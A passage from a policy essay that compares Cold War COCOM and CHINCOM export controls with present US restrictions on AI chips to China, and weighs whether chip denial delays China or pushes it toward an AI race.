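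Older machines need extra passes to make finer patterns, and each pass can introduce defects. If a chip has ten fine layers and each pass spoils 2 percent of chips, one pass per layer leaves 82 percent of the chips usable, while four passes per layer leave 45 percent. SMIC has nevertheless used older machines to make chips that the controls were meant to prevent.

Soviet buyers could apparently turn from Toshiba Machine to a French rival, but no other company can fill an order that ASML refuses. The Soviet record therefore probably understates what a single supplier can withhold. China has responded by trying to build its own machines, and Huawei has hired many former ASML employees for a research center with a staff of 30,000. The Soviet Union rarely got such people. Galeev and Sastry treat Barr and Sarant, the American engineers who helped promote Zelenograd, as exceptions, while China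 has recruited systematically from ASML and TSMC.

AI training also needs far more chips than most Soviet military projects did. The Elbrus factory built at most ten computers a year, and a single smuggled VAX justified an international operation. Smugglers can still meet part of the demand for AI chips. Lind and Mastanduno quote an estimate that even the thousands of chips in a supercomputer could be carried in shoeboxes. But a developer also needs servers, cooling and spare parts to run the chips for months.

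A country short of chips may still have enough for one favored project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but it considers China's ability to concentrate its chips more important than the totals. A training run on 100,000 chips would use only about 2 percent of China's supply. The Soviet armed forces similarly had first claim on scarce components. China does not yet seem to concentrate its chips efficiently. Galeev and Sastry report wasteful hoarding by companies and local governments, a milder version of the Soviet scramble for IBM computers, and Beijing is trying to coordinate provincial policies to reduce the waste.

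Renting computers abroad has no close Cold War equivalent. COCOM's conditions on large computers relied on Western staff visiting the Soviet computer room, and a buyer who broke his promise still had the machine. An owner who rents out computing keeps the chips and can cut off the customer at any time. Renting is easier to start than smuggling, and also easier to stop if the owner knows who the customer is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips, notice diversions and block equivalent access through the cloud, although the controls provide none of these abilities. Galeev and Sastry favor a registry to track each chip, which COCOM also lacked.

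The most advanced chips are now commercial products, the reverse of the Soviet pattern. Nvidia designs its best chips for companies that run data centers, and armies adapt what those companies use. Officials therefore cannot protect military technology by controlling only military goods. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that found China's nuclear weapons academy had acquired Intel and Nvidia chips, versions of which were sold on a Chinese shopping site. Every effective restriction on such chips also affects ordinary customers, which helps explain both the pressure to expand the control list and the resistance to expanding it.

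### The China differential

China has previously been under a harsher embargo than the Soviet Union. In 1949 a paper by President Truman's National Security Council, NSC 41, considered how to trade with China's new communist government. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* sets out the paper's four arguments against severe restrictions. Britain and other allies would probably not join in, pressure might rally the Chinese behind their government, and cutting Japan off from China would make Japan depend on the United States. Above all, an embargo would leave little room to negotiate and would push Beijing toward Moscow.

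The Korean War led the United States to set this advice aside, and by December 1950 it had imposed a full embargo on China. In January 1952 COCOM's members made their controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the China differential. Washington wanted a separate organization to enforce it, but Britain, France and Canada objected, and the governments settled for a China committee, CHINCOM, under COCOM. Britain worried about Hong Kong. By American estimates, Japan had historically sent 18 percent of its exports to China and bought 25 percent of its imports there. It accepted the embargo under heavy pressure.

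China and the Soviet Union signed their alliance in February 1950, before the differential was introduced. The differential then left China with few suppliers outside the Soviet bloc, as NSC 41 had warned. NSC 41 also predicted that China would come to resent its economic dependence on Moscow. The alliance broke down around 1960, mostly over ideology, nuclear weapons and leadership of the communist world. Economic dependence may have added to the ill feeling, but those disputes were serious enough to break the alliance without it.

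Export controls on China followed the political relationship more than they shaped it. COCOM absorbed CHINCOM in 1957, but the United States kept its own stricter rules until Nixon removed them, which Marks describes as a way to encourage the existing Sino-Soviet split. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington began to favor Beijing openly, and under Reagan China could buy technology at twice the level allowed to the Soviet Union before the invasion.

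The episode still affects how Beijing sees the present rules. According to Galeev and Sastry, Chinese policy discussions dwell on CHINCOM more than on COCOM. CHINCOM punished China for fighting in Korea, while COCOM was a long-term effort to stay ahead of a rival. A government that remembers CHINCOM may see hostility where American officials believe they are only protecting a lead.

### Would China race without the controls?

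Export controls delay a government that already intends to race, but they may lead one with no such plan to start racing by convincing it that it is in danger. A government's plans and spending before the controls are the best guide to whether it already intended to race.

The Soviet Union would probably have pursued the arms race anyway, since its military buildup continued through détente. Export refusals led Moscow to build more things for itself, such as pipeline turbines, but there is little sign that they led it to build more weapons.

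China's effort to make its own chips also began before the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* traces Beijing's concern about dependence on foreign chips back more than a decade and argues that Beijing intends to buy American chips while building its own. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in government support between 2014 and 2030. But it also reports that spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, when overall chip investment dipped. The controls may not have started the program, but they probably influenced where the money went.

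Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the 2022 controls at the White House and later testified to Congress for Anthropic, thinks there is almost no chance of stopping China's drive for self-sufficiency. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he asks where China would be if it had chips as well as talent and energy. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* likewise rejects the claim that controls backfired by speeding up Chinese industry. These arguments are persuasive about chips, but a country can want its own chip industry without racing to build the most powerful AI.

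Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) address that second kind of race in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, exposes a country to being overtaken, to war, and to losing control of the AI. They do not think China is racing yet, at least in public, but believe it may feel compelled to if Americans insist that a race is under way. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

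Rendall and colleagues blame the race story more than the chip controls. They mention the controls mainly as evidence that Washington is not racing consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened them. Their argument implies that strict controls could look like racing, but they cite no Chinese decision that the controls caused. Their reading of China also depends on what Beijing discloses, which is less than it used to be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that China stopped submitting machines to a public ranking of supercomputers in 2022, after earlier announcements had led to American restrictions, and suggests that the chip controls may have made Chinese owners even more secretive.

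Denying technology to a rival could plausibly feed a race by increasing secrecy, because a government that cannot see the other side's progress may prepare for the worst. The ranking is some evidence that American restrictions increased secrecy, but nobody has shown that the resulting uncertainty changed what either government built.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives another reason not to race. Safety researchers learn by testing AI systems and by using them as assistants. If developers reach the next level of capability after six months instead of a year, researchers have half as long to learn from each level before facing a more dangerous one.

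Supporters of controls agree that haste is dangerous but see that as a reason for controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls could create a margin over China, and that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make AI safe. Without a lead, he argued, neither side could risk slowing down. But American models are ahead by an estimated seven to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most of their lead.

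Amodei's argument also requires the leader to use its lead to proceed cautiously. Harold Brown's Pentagon used export controls to protect its lead over Moscow and used that lead to develop better weapons. AI companies may behave differently if they fear their own product, which few Cold War weapon makers did. But there is no example in COCOM's history of a government slowing down because an embargo had made it feel safe.

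Some proposals borrow from nuclear controls instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let restricted countries buy more chips if they gave verifiable assurances. It admits that any such system encourages smuggling, domestic supply chains and methods that need fewer chips. But a country that can earn access has less reason to see the controls as an attack, if the offer is genuine. COCOM did something similar on a small scale when it allowed computer sales subject to inspection, and the weak point of those sales was checking how buyers used the machines.

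The value of chip denial also depends on how soon the most powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses Sullivan and Tal Feldman's January 2026 point that many decisions about chip exports depend on this forecast. If superintelligence is two or three years away, a delay of that length could matter more than anything Chinese factories achieve in the 2030s. If it is twenty years away, China will have had time to build its own machines, and the United States will have lost customers and strained its alliances for a temporary advantage. Lind and Mastanduno's view that chokepoints work best before the target adapts supports the controls if superintelligence is near and counts against them if it is distant.
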